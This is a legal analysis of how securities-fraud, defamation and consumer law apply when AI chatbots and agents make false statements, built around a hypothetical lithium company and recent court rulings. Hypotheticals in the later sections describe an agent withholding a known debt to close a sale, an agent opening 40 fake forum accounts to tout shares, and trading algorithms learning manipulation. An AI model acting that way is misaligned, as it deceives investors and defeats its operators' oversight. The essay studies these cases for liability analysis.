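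*Structural Scienter*, a 2024 note in the *Columbia Law Review*, sorts the federal appeals courts into three groups. The Fourth, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits start from the ordinary rule that an employer is responsible for its employees. The Sixth Circuit gives particular weight to senior managers. The Second and Ninth Circuits have been open to collective scienter, but as of the note, neither had relied on it to let a case proceed.

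Exxon Mobil benefited from a strict version of the rule in 2026, when investors accused it of overstating the value of its oil and gas assets. Goodwin's *Jury Returns Complete Defense Verdict for Exxon and Its Officers* (2026) explains that the trial judge in Texas told jurors that a company has scienter only if "a single corporate official" has it, and that they could not combine what different employees knew. They could consider officials who had made or approved the statement, or who had "furnished information or language" for it. The jury found for Exxon after a 14-day trial. Under the same instruction, the lithium company would have a good defence in version C, because the language came from software, which is not an official.

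The Sixth Circuit adopted its rule in *Omnicare* (2014). According to Orrick's *Circuits Split on When to Impute Employees' Knowledge to Corporation*, the judges worried that a company might otherwise be liable because "a low-level employee, perhaps in another country, knew something to the contrary". In a later case against General Cable, an executive allegedly learned of theft and accounting errors in Brazil in January 2012 but did not tell the company until September. Simpson Thacher (2016) reports that the court attributed the executive's knowledge to General Cable but not his state of mind, even if he was reckless, because he had not made the public misstatement himself.

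The Second Circuit is more flexible about what investors must show at the start of a case. In *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc* (2008), a pension fund had bought about $450,000 of bonds backed by loans to buyers of manufactured homes. When many of the borrowers defaulted, the fund accused Dynex of hiding its careless lending. The court held that the fund had to allege facts strongly suggesting that "someone whose intent could be imputed to the corporation" had scienter, but did not have to name a guilty employee.

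They borrowed an example from the Seventh Circuit. If General Motors announced that it had sold one million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, a court could infer that officials who knew better had approved the announcement. If an AI agent on the General Motors website gave a customer the same figure, a court could not draw that inference, because the size of the error would suggest that nobody had checked the figure.

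The pension fund lost because it pointed only to raw data about loan collections and could not identify a report that showed what was wrong. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), a case about surgical gowns that had allegedly failed quality tests, the Second Circuit also required "connective tissue" between the employees who knew about a problem and the public statement. The law firm Freshfields notes that the investors might have succeeded if they had specifically alleged that senior officers received warnings and ignored them.

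Recklessness is a more promising basis for investors' claims when no person wrote the words. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* quotes a common definition of recklessness as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that creates a danger of misleading investors. The defendant must either have known of the danger or have faced one so obvious that they "must have been aware of it". The blog suggests courts may have to decide whether using AI to draft disclosures is reckless.

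Using AI to draft statements surely isn't always reckless, since a company that has its lawyers check the draft is taking ordinary care. Version C is closer to reckless, because nobody reads the agent's answers before investors do. If the company tested the agent on 500 questions about its filings and found one error, it was careless at most. If an employee warned the chief executive that the agent often got the debt wrong, and he launched it anyway, a court could find him reckless. He made that decision himself, so the buyer would not need to prove what the software knew.

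### What Meta knew in *Bouck*

The March 2026 ruling in *Bouck* took a different approach. Chief Judge Seeborg was considering a claim for aiding and abetting fraud, which under California law requires actual knowledge of the fraud. As the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy show, he found, without identifying any employee who knew of the fraud, that a jury could infer that Meta did.

Seeborg acknowledged that a company does not usually know about a fraud just because the fraud passed through a routine review. Courts have often required further evidence that the company knew about the fraudster. He thought such evidence was unnecessary here because the advertisements were "facially ridiculous". The one with Savita Subramanian's picture, for example, promised daily returns three to four times what US shares earn in an average year.

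Meta replied that its review relied heavily on automated systems, which might miss violations. Seeborg called this argument "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software for the first check and could not then claim ignorance. He added that if a scammer asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns, there was "at least a fact question" about whether Meta learned of the fraud then, before the review.

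Eric Goldman, writing on his blog, called this reasoning superficial. He thought the judge was really deciding when a machine "knows" something, and never explained how to tell. Goldman also considered another reading, that Meta had been wilfully blind by leaving the review to software. Companies now use software to screen much of their material without human involvement, so he thought a court should examine that practice carefully before condemning it.

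Goldman is right about the gap in the ruling. Seeborg wrote that even a cursory look at the advertisement "would warrant suspicion", but suspicion is not actual knowledge, and perhaps nobody looked. Wilful blindness does not easily fill the gap either. Under the Supreme Court's definition, a wilfully blind person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning it. A company that scans every advertisement for fraud is trying to find it, even if the scanner is poor. The argument for wilful blindness would be stronger if the scanner had rated an advertisement 80 percent likely to be fraudulent and managers had set it to block only those above 95 percent.

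Still, if a human reviewer had read the advertisement and recognised the scam, a court might have attributed that knowledge to Meta. Meta should not be able to avoid that attribution by replacing the reviewer with a program, as its position would allow.

The argument that Meta learned of the fraud from the prompt works only when the request looks fraudulent. In version A of the lithium example, the promoter types that the company has signed a contract with a carmaker, and nothing in his request shows that this is false. In version B, he asks only for "ads that get sign-ups".

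### Software as a tool

The most conservative answer is to treat software as a tool and look for intent in the people who use it. In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, a speech at Yale in February 2024, Gary Gensler, who was then chair of the SEC, adopted three categories from a paper by Robin Feldman and Kara Stein:

- **Programmable harm.** Someone designs or tunes an algorithm to defraud people. Gensler said this was simply fraud.
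- **Predictable harm.** Someone deploys a model despite foreseeable risks. Gensler would ask whether they had knowingly or recklessly disregarded those risks, or acted unreasonably. He expected them to test the model, put guardrails in place and keep monitoring it, especially if it could learn and change.
- **Unpredictable harm.** Nobody could have foreseen what the model did. Gensler left this to the courts, but thought most cases would fall into the other two categories.

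Gensler's approach works well for invented claims, because developers and their customers know that models sometimes make things up. It works less well when software discovers a form of misconduct by itself. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, describes simulations in which he and his colleagues told trading algorithms only to maximise profit. Each algorithm also held a contract whose value depended on the average price of trades in the market. The algorithms learned to trade heavily at a loss to move that average, because they gained more on the contract than they lost on the trades.

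A person who traded that way on purpose would probably have committed market manipulation. Two different training methods produced the same result, so it was not a quirk of one program. But after this work, a firm that trains an algorithm only to maximise profit, and gives it a similar contract, will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen this kind of harm.

Lawyers have since raised the same concern about AI agents. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Joe Hall writes that manipulation law assumes "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market" and that agents threaten this assumption. A PYMNTS article (2025) warns of a similar gap in criminal law, where intent usually separates innocent conduct from crime.

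### Objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts stop looking for subjective intent and instead presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. Where the law requires recklessness or knowledge from a person, they would ask whether the companies that designed, maintained and deployed the software acted reasonably.

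Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that the law's reason for considering subjective intent does not apply to software. The law often protects people who make honest mistakes because they might otherwise be afraid to speak or act, but software has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. Their example is a model that invents a list of crimes when someone asks about a particular person. They would treat the model like a defective product rather than a reckless journalist, and ask whether its designers had tested it and built reasonable filters. Users who publish the invented allegations would have their own duty to check them.

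The argument is persuasive about software, but less so about the companies that would pay. Fear of liability can lead a small developer to withdraw a useful product. Ayres and Balkin partly answer this objection by requiring only reasonable care, which an honest developer can take.

A more serious obstacle is that courts cannot adopt this standard under Rule 10b-5. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that negligence is not enough for a private suit under section 10(b), so Congress would have to change the law.

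In December 2023, Senator Mark Warner proposed the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act, which would have made anyone who deployed an AI model, or caused someone else to deploy it, liable for the model's securities violations unless they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent them. Rauterberg points out that this would essentially replace scienter with negligence. Congress did not pass the bill.

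Choudhuri worries that such a law would punish people for conduct they could not have foreseen, though the defence for reasonable steps would protect many of them. Choudhuri prefers a sliding scale, with strict liability for companies that prepare registration statements using autonomous AI without safeguards. Investors would still have to prove scienter when AI only helped draft routine disclosures under close supervision.

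### Treating the software's conduct as the company's

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without deciding whether the system has a mind. Courts already do this for corporations. Contract law also binds a business to deals that its software makes without human review, because the business chose to deploy the software. Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies it acts for, without making the system a legal person.

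They support this with an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a working server while the researchers kept breaking things, such as by removing software it needed. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but never changed its goal. Courts often treat this kind of persistence as evidence of purpose. But scienter is an intent to deceive, and an agent can pursue a goal such as "get sign-ups" without tracking whether its claims are true.

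Version C is a better case for their approach. The agent speaks for the lithium company, and the debt is in the filing it was supposed to consult. If an employee had read the filing and then told the buyer there was no debt, the company would probably have scienter. The agent may have misread the filing, as an employee might. But if its logs showed that it had found the $3 million debt and left it out because the buyer seemed ready to invest, that would look much more like a lie. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents can already deceive people by strategically withholding information, and rejects the older view that they are machines that merely follow their programming.

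Another approach treats a company's records as part of what it knows. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) draws on a philosophical theory that a mind can include things outside the head, such as a notebook, and proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge. If a company knows whatever its systems can readily retrieve, the lithium company knew about the debt and what its agent had told the buyer.

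Courts would have to change their approach to treat storing a prompt as knowing what was in it. The pension fund in *Dynex* lost because raw data was not enough, and an app's stored prompts are also raw data. If storage counted as knowledge, a company with millions of users would be treated as knowing about almost every fraud they committed with its app. But the distinction between data and reports is weakening, because a model can summarise thousands of prompts in minutes. If an app builder's software produced a weekly list of suspicious accounts, investors could point to a specific report even if nobody had opened it, which the pension fund could not do.

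*Structural Scienter* proposes, more modestly, that courts also consider how a company has organised itself, including its efforts to comply with the law, because keeping information from a company's spokespeople makes fraud easier and scienter harder to prove. Under this test, a builder that arranged for no employee ever to see complaints would do worse than one whose staff missed a single complaint in a well-run system.

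### Three sets of facts

In version B, the advertising app invents a guarantee that investors will double their money in 90 days. If a court has already decided that the app's builder made or spread this claim, only the builder's state of mind is still in dispute.

**The builder's knowledge that some customers commit fraud is not enough.** Any company that sells software to thousands of small businesses knows that a few of them are dishonest. The builder can know that without knowing that this guarantee is false, and selling an ordinary product despite that general knowledge is not an extreme departure from ordinary care.

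**The builder ignores a specific complaint.** Suppose an investor sends the builder a screenshot of the guarantee and explains that the company has no working mine. If the head of the advertising product reads the message and lets the app keep running the advertisement, investors have good evidence of recklessness, and perhaps of actual knowledge. If only a junior support worker reads it, many courts would hesitate to attribute that worker's state of mind to the builder. If a chatbot answers the complaint and no person reads it, investors would need something like Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck*. In each case, the complaint helps only people who bought after it arrived.

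**Tests show that the model often invents claims.** Suppose engineers request 1,000 investment advertisements and find made-up returns in 120 of them. The head of product reads the results and launches the app without a filter, because a filter would reduce clicks. This is the strongest of the three for a Rule 10b-5 claim, because an identifiable manager knew about the danger and accepted it for profit. Unlike the complaint, the tests can help every later buyer. But they would be weaker evidence for a California aiding-and-abetting claim, because they do not show that anyone knew about this promoter's fraud.

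A builder that does not test its model avoids creating one kind of evidence against itself, but it can still face the argument that the danger was obvious. That argument is easier to make when other companies routinely test for the danger. The error rate also matters. A manager who launches a model that invents a return once in 100,000 advertisements has probably not been reckless, and adding a filter would strengthen the manager's defence.

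### Rules that require less than scienter

| Rule | Who can bring a case | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors and the SEC | Intent or, in most courts, a high degree of recklessness |
| Aiding and abetting under section 20(e) of the 1934 Act | The SEC | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Aiding and abetting fraud under state law | Victims, in states that allow it | Generally actual knowledge in New York and California |
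| Section 17(a)(1) of the 1933 Act | The SEC | Same as Rule 10b-5 |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) of the 1933 Act | The SEC | Negligence |
| Section 11 of the 1933 Act | Investors who bought securities issued under a false registration statement | None for the issuer; directors and underwriters have a defence if they took reasonable care |
| FTC Act, for a company's own deceptive claims | The FTC | None |
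| FTC Act, for supplying a product with honest uses | The FTC | Knowledge or reason to know, on the FTC's current view |

The SEC's negligence claims fit AI errors much better than Rule 10b-5 does. If the lithium company were selling new shares through its website, and its untested agent told buyers that it had no debt, the SEC could argue that the company had obtained money "by means of" a false statement under section 17(a)(2). The SEC would have to show only that a reasonable company would have tested the agent. The argument is harder if a buyer got her shares from another investor, because the lithium company would not have received her money.

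Section 11 goes further. If a company uses AI to draft a registration statement and the draft lists a customer that does not exist, the company is liable to investors even if every employee honestly believed the customer was real. Choudhuri describes section 11 as a negligence standard, which is roughly right for directors and underwriters but understates the issuer's liability. The section covers only certain people, such as the issuer, its directors, the underwriters and experts who agree to be named, so a software company is not liable under it just because its model wrote a false paragraph. It also does not cover a chatbot's answers or social media advertisements, so the lithium buyer could not use it.

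## 2023 to 2026: app builders and model developers

An app builder or model developer that knew about a false claim is a primary violator only if it also made the claim, spread it or did something else deceptive. It is hard to settle whether either company did so in version B of the lithium example, where the advertising app generates a guarantee that investors will double their money in 90 days. Nobody at either company wrote the guarantee and the promoter did not ask for it, but both companies and the promoter influenced it.

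### How companies share control over an output

A language model writes a few letters at a time, picking each piece of text from continuations that its training makes likely. An app can change the result by adding instructions or documents to the user's request, by adjusting settings such as how much the drafts vary, or by filtering the model's output. In version B, any of these could have contributed to the guarantee.

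| Control | Who usually holds it | How it could have led to the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Model developer, or anyone who trains the model further | The model learned from many advertisements that promise high returns |
| System prompt | App builder | It asks for persuasive copy and does not forbid financial promises |
| Retrieved documents, which the app looks up and adds to the request | App builder, or the customer who supplies them | The app adds old advertisements that got many clicks, and one of them promised a return |
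| Settings | App builder, within limits the developer sets | The app requests ten varied drafts and puts the most clickable first |
| Filters | Developer and app builder, separately | Neither company checks for guaranteed returns |
| User's prompt | User | The promoter asks for sign-ups and supplies almost no facts |

The developer has the most influence over what the model tends to write across millions of requests, but little over any one sentence. The app builder knows what the product is for and can forbid the model from making certain categories of claims. The promoter cannot change the model's training or see the system prompt, but he can read the finished draft and decide not to use it.

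The German cosmetic clinic Aesthetify tried to use this division of control as a defence. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether its managing directors, two doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were and offered an appointment. Neither doctor has that qualification, and the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued.

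The clinic said that an outside firm had developed, configured and trained the chatbot, using only text from the clinic's website, which never called the two men specialists. It argued that nobody could tell whether the answer was caused by the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on 12 May 2026 that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own conduct. The judges thought the clinic had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated, because it had easily fixed the problem after the association complained. The clinic had the chatbot reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The judges therefore did not need to know which part of the system had gone wrong. The ruling was not yet final in June, according to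 CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

American courts could use similar evidence. The federal rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove fault, but allow it as proof of control if the defendant disputes having control. However, a company's ability to fix its chatbot does not show when it learned of the problem.

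### Companies that speak through their own software

In a dispute over a bereavement fare, Air Canada made a bolder argument than the clinic. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to the airline's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused.

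In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not give him a copy.

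DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Canadian and German rulings as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to a chatbot's statements as to the rest of a website. Both rulings support treating the lithium company as the speaker in version C, where its AI agent denies a debt that appears in the company's own filing. But Moffatt only had to prove carelessness, and Rivers did not discuss who had built the chatbot.

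In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over its AI Overviews. Google had a better argument that it was only passing on other people's words, because the overviews summarise web pages. When someone searched for a German publishing house, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious firms in the overview, and the first source listed did not mention the publisher.

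German law usually treats a search engine as only indirectly responsible for what it finds, so it has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges held Google directly responsible because the overview was Google's own statement, with its own wording and structure and claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that people are normally liable for a false statement even if readers could have checked it, and that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

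They also worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since no outside website had made the false claims. Justice Breyer raised a similar problem in *Janus* with his example of the innocent board, but the majority was willing to leave investors without a remedy. The Munich court did not have to find fault before ordering Google to stop. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor, a journalist at Deutsche Welle.

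Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a trend because courts in Hamburg and Frankfurt have also accepted that companies can be liable for what their AI systems write. He concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". This fairly describes the position of companies that answer the public under their own name, but it is less helpful for an app builder whose customer reads a draft and publishes it.

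### Defamation suits in the United States

American plaintiffs have mostly tested AI companies' responsibility for false text by suing for defamation. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link, but produced a summary after further requests. The summary falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and never published it.

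Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, before trial. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the judge's reasoning at length. She gave three independent grounds:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. He knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen its warnings, and was asking about a lawsuit that was filed after the date when its information ended.
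2. Walters had not proved that OpenAI was negligent or acted with actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. He argued that releasing a product known to make mistakes was negligent. The judge thought that would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been.
3. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

Goldman thinks the case is so weak that it offers only limited guidance. The judge did not base her ruling for OpenAI on the idea that it was not a publisher, and she measured its care against that of "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position".

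Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has more evidence of harm. It sued Google in March 2025 after customers cancelled contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had found through Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge held that it had asked too late, without deciding whether it was liable (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). If the customers' accounts are true, they acted on the false statement, which Riehl never did.

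Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has sued two AI companies. He settled with Meta in August 2025 and sued Google in Delaware that October over 22 statements, including claims that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. He had publicly complained about an earlier Google chatbot in December 2023, and says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements came on 14 August.

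Google argued that Starbuck had misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone the statements had misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the case proceed (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia judge had ruled after seeing evidence, including about the warnings, and because nobody had told OpenAI about the problem in advance. Starbuck must eventually prove that the people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice, but at this stage it was enough that his letters might have reached them.

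The judge also accepted two of the chatbot's own statements as possible evidence. One was that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, and the other was that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm people like him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe software he had called a habitual liar. That is a good objection, since the chatbot could have made up these statements too. But at this stage, a plaintiff in Delaware only has to show that a claim is possible. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must allege facts that strongly suggest scienter, and such statements from a chatbot would probably not be enough.

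In *Starbuck*, Google assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the case does not settle that question. Google's three arguments were about publication, actual malice and damages, and none relied on Section 230.

### Why a publisher may not be a maker

In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to at least one person other than its subject. A writer, an editor and a newspaper can all publish the same sentence, and someone who repeats a libel is generally as liable as the person who first published it. The *Janus* rule is much narrower because it treats only the person with ultimate authority over a statement as its maker.

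Suppose Ruth, the accountant, writes in the lithium company's report that a rival mining company bribes officials, knowing this is false. The rival can sue both Ruth and the lithium company for defamation. An investor who buys the lithium company's shares because of the same sentence can treat only the company as the sentence's maker. In many states a private person can also win a defamation case by proving negligence, which is never enough under Rule 10b-5.

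So even if Starbuck wins, his case will not establish that a model developer makes every statement its model writes. The two tests are most likely to give the same result when one company generates an answer and delivers it directly to the reader, as Google did in Munich.

### The app builder

In version A of the lithium example, the promoter invents a supply contract and the app makes his advertisement punchier. The app's builder is at most a speechwriter who does not know that the speech is false. The builder does not spread the lie either, because the app returns the draft only to the promoter.

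Version B is harder because the false guarantee came from the builder's product. Investors could argue that a speechwriter works from the speaker's own facts and policies, whereas this app invented a promise and ranked it first to attract clicks. A promoter who publishes the top draft without reading it resembles an actor delivering a playwright's lines.

The builder has the better argument. Ruth invented the false bank balance, but under *Janus* she is still not its maker. The promoter could have chosen one of the other nine drafts or deleted the sentence. He failed to use that authority when he didn't read the draft, but he did not give it to the builder. As in version A, the builder only sends a draft back to its customer, so it would probably win under both tests, even if its managers knew that the app often invented returns.

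That could change if the app publishes advertisements on its own. Suppose the builder adds an autopilot feature, and the promoter connects his social media account, sets a weekly budget and turns the feature on. Each day the app writes and posts new advertisements and drops the ones that get few clicks. One day it posts the guarantee, and the promoter never sees it.

As with Meta's tools, the promoter and the builder could both be makers. But this builder acts through the promoter's account and under a contract the promoter can cancel, so investors would do better to argue that the builder disseminated the guarantee. If a manager had received a complaint about this guarantee and left the autopilot running, the buyer would have a plausible case for primary liability.

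Some builders might design a product for fraud, and Just Security compares two criminal cases that help identify them. Employees of Backpage, a classified advertising site, removed explicit language from prostitution advertisements before publishing them, and coached advertisers on how to get past its moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx gave illegal online pharmacies the same delivery service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the charges four days into the trial. Just Security suggests looking at how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them.

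Suppose a builder advertises its app as a way to raise the price of obscure shares, and includes templates for fake supply contracts. The marketing would be strong evidence of intent, but it would not make the builder the maker of an advertisement that a customer publishes. Backpage published the advertisements it edited, whereas this app returns its output to the customer. The customer knows that the contract is fake, so the builder's sale to the customer does not by itself deceive anyone.

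The SEC could charge this builder with aiding and abetting, and might argue that forging a contract is deceptive in itself, like the fictitious prescriptions at Medly. The FTC might also treat the app as a means of deception, because it has far fewer honest uses than Rytr's review writer. Investors would have a weaker case. It would be strongest if an advertisement showed them the forged contract, because they would then have seen the builder's own forgery, but a court might still call the forgery drafting.

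In version C, the lithium company is the maker of the false answer whether it built the agent itself or bought it from a vendor, as the German clinic did. If it built the agent, it is also the app builder.

The vendor could still be a disseminator. Its servers deliver every answer to investors, and nobody at the lithium company reviews the answers first. If the vendor's managers learn that the agent keeps denying the $3 million debt and leave it running to keep the client, they are knowingly sending investors a false statement. That is close to what Francis Lorenzo did, even if everyone at the lithium company honestly believes that the agent works.

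### The model developer

The developer is further from the public than the app builder in all three versions. If the app is a speechwriter, the developer is more like the person who taught the speechwriter. In version B, the way the developer trained the model may have made a draft promising a guaranteed return more likely, but the developer did not decide to rank that draft first or to publish it.

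Investors have a slightly better argument in Version C. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the buyer reads its unchecked answer seconds later. But the developer sends the answer to the business that requested it, which decides what its website shows. Scienter would also be very hard to prove, because the developer handles huge numbers of requests and nobody there is likely to know about this one. According to Just Security, the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from primary criminal liability for the same reason.

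A developer that deliberately trains a model to deceive is in a different position. Starbuck alleges something like this, though his evidence so far is mainly the chatbot's own statement. Suppose a developer secretly owns shares in a lithium company and trains its model to deny that the company has any debt. Hundreds of honest businesses, unaware of this, use the model to answer investors' questions.

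Each business would be the maker of the answers it gives, and none would have scienter. The developer would have engaged in planned, deceptive conduct, so the SEC would have a strong scheme case. Private investors would have to overcome *Stoneridge*, because the public knew nothing about the training. But nobody reviews an answer before the investor reads it, so the training might make the lie nearly inevitable, which the suppliers' sham contracts in that case did not. This is the most promising way for investors to hold a developer primarily liable when it does not deal with them directly, though it requires extreme facts.

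Publishing a model's weights usually leaves its developer with even less control over what the model writes. Once an app builder has copied the weights to its own computers, the developer cannot see requests, add a filter or close an account. The builder may also train the model further, so that a false claim reflects the builder's choices more than the developer's. A licence can forbid fraud, but the developer may never learn of a breach. None of this would excuse the developer that trained its model to lie about lithium, since it did so before it published the weights.

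### When one company does both

Some companies both train a model and sell the product that uses it. If the company behind the advertising app had also trained the model, it could no longer blame a supplier for the guarantee. It would have all the test results, the system prompt and the customer complaints, which might make scienter easier to prove. But the promoter would still decide whether to publish, so filling both roles would not by itself make the company the maker in version A or B.

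The position changes when such a developer answers the public directly. Suppose the lithium buyer skips the company's website and asks a general chatbot whether the company has any debt. The chatbot, which its developer runs under its own brand, answers that the company has none. The developer trained the model, wrote the system prompt, chose how the chatbot searches for information and delivered the answer. The buyer supplied only the question. No other business had authority over the answer, and she would naturally attribute it to the developer.

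The developer is probably the maker here. It would struggle to use Section 230 if its model invented the answer, though less so if the chatbot accurately quoted a false statement from someone else's website. She would still have to prove scienter, so her claim would probably fail if nobody at the developer knew of the error. She could also hardly argue that she relied on the answer if she had told the chatbot to pretend that every company was free of debt.

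### Contract terms and warnings

Under OpenAI's terms, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy", according to the think tank AEI. Such terms help a defendant more under *Janus* than in a defamation case. If the contract gives the promoter the final decision on every advertisement, the builder can cite it as evidence that the promoter had ultimate authority. But a court should give the term little weight if an autopilot posts advertisements before the promoter can read them. The contract may also require the promoter to reimburse the builder for any damages, but that affects only who pays in the end.

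A warning helps most when the same person reads both the warning and the false statement. Riehl read both, which is partly why Walters lost. In versions A and B, the app warns the promoter, but the lithium buyer sees only his advertisement.

In version C, the lithium company could put a warning beside the agent's answers, and a court might consider it when deciding whether the buyer reasonably relied on them. But section 29(a) of the 1934 Act voids any term that makes an investor give up the Act's protection, so the company could not make her agree not to sue. A general notice that AI makes mistakes also gives the company little protection for a specific answer about an existing debt, and would give even less if the company had advertised the agent as a quick way to get reliable information from its filings.

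### Agents that deceive unasked

Choudhuri argues that AI systems can produce deceptive or manipulative conduct that goes against their programming. Suppose that in version C the lithium company tells its agent both to answer from the filings and to persuade visitors to buy shares. The agent denies the debt because mentioning it would put the buyer off, though no employee asked it to lie.

The company is still the maker of the statement. Similarly, the law generally holds employers liable for lies a salesman tells on the job, even if they told him to be honest. Whether the company could have foreseen the lie matters to scienter, which investors must prove separately, but not to whether the company made the statement. Some new statutes also bar companies from arguing that an AI system acted on its own.

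The cause of the lie can matter more to the other companies. If the vendor used its standard system prompt to instruct every agent to play down bad news, it contributed more than if the lithium company had added that instruction. If the developer's training rewarded answers that pleased people, the developer contributed too. Neither company becomes the maker for that reason, but a manager who knew about the tendency and kept supplying the agent would be in a worse position than one who had no warning of it.

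An agent might also deceive people somewhere its owner never intended it to speak. Suppose the lithium company gives its agent internet access and tells it to raise interest in the shares. The agent opens 40 accounts on an investment forum and posts as delighted shareholders. A company can make a statement under a false name, so the posts could be the company's statements even though they don't carry its name. The company supplied both the goal and the access, so a court could reasonably attribute the posts to it. The argument would be weaker if the agent had broken into the forum by bypassing the company's security controls.

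The fake accounts would also be deceptive conduct beyond the false statements, which the Second Circuit requires for scheme liability. Choudhuri describes AI as an "active disseminator" of deceptive information and thinks scheme liability fits it well. But Rule 10b-5 applies to persons, so a court would still have to attribute the agent's conduct to a company and find that the company had scienter.

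Lawmakers could complicate this by making some AI-run businesses legal persons. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July for the AIC, a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. If an AIC answered investors' questions, it might be the maker of its own statements. Its owner could then argue that it was only a shareholder, as OIS did in the Madoff case, and investors might have to sue the owner as a control person. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would also be more plausible if the chatbot were a separate company.

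### Evidence that could decide a case

The promoter in version B will say that the app invented the guarantee, and the builder will say that the promoter chose to publish it. A complete log could settle both points. It would include the promoter's request, the system prompt in use that day, any documents the app retrieved, all ten drafts and their ranking, the promoter's edits, and whether he or the autopilot posted the final version. It might also show how long he had the guarantee on his screen, which could be as little as two seconds.

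An expert could then test what each company contributed. Suppose the same request produces a promise of a guaranteed return in 40 of 200 attempts with the builder's system prompt, but in only two of 200 without it. That would suggest the builder's instructions mattered more than the developer's training. The expert would need the original version of the model, since a newer one might behave differently, but the developer may have withdrawn it by the time of trial.

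The builder's default prompts and marketing would help show what it intended the app to do. A template headed "guaranteed returns" is worse for the builder than a blank box where the promoter typed those words. Instructing the model never to promise returns would help the builder, unless the builder's own tests showed that the model often ignored the instruction.

Google's records could resolve several questions that Judge Adams left open in *Starbuck*. They may show what Starbuck typed before the chatbot accused him of crimes, which warnings it displayed, and whether 2.8 million other people received false statements about him.

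## 2023 to 2026: model hosts and compute providers

Many app builders don't train their own model or own the computers that run it. The builder of the advertising app in version B might pick a model whose weights anyone can download and pay a model host to run it. The host might rent its chips from a compute provider. Neither the host nor the compute provider asked for the guarantee that investors will double their money, but both could probably pay damages, so the lithium buyer's lawyer would at least consider suing them.

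### What they do and what they can see

A model host's basic service is storing models. A developer uploads a file of weights with a written description, called a model card, and other people download the weights. Hosts usually let visitors search the models and sort them by popularity, and some feature particular models on their front page. Hosts also set rules for uploads and remove models that break them, often after a complaint. Many also run models for customers, who send requests and get answers without downloading the weights.

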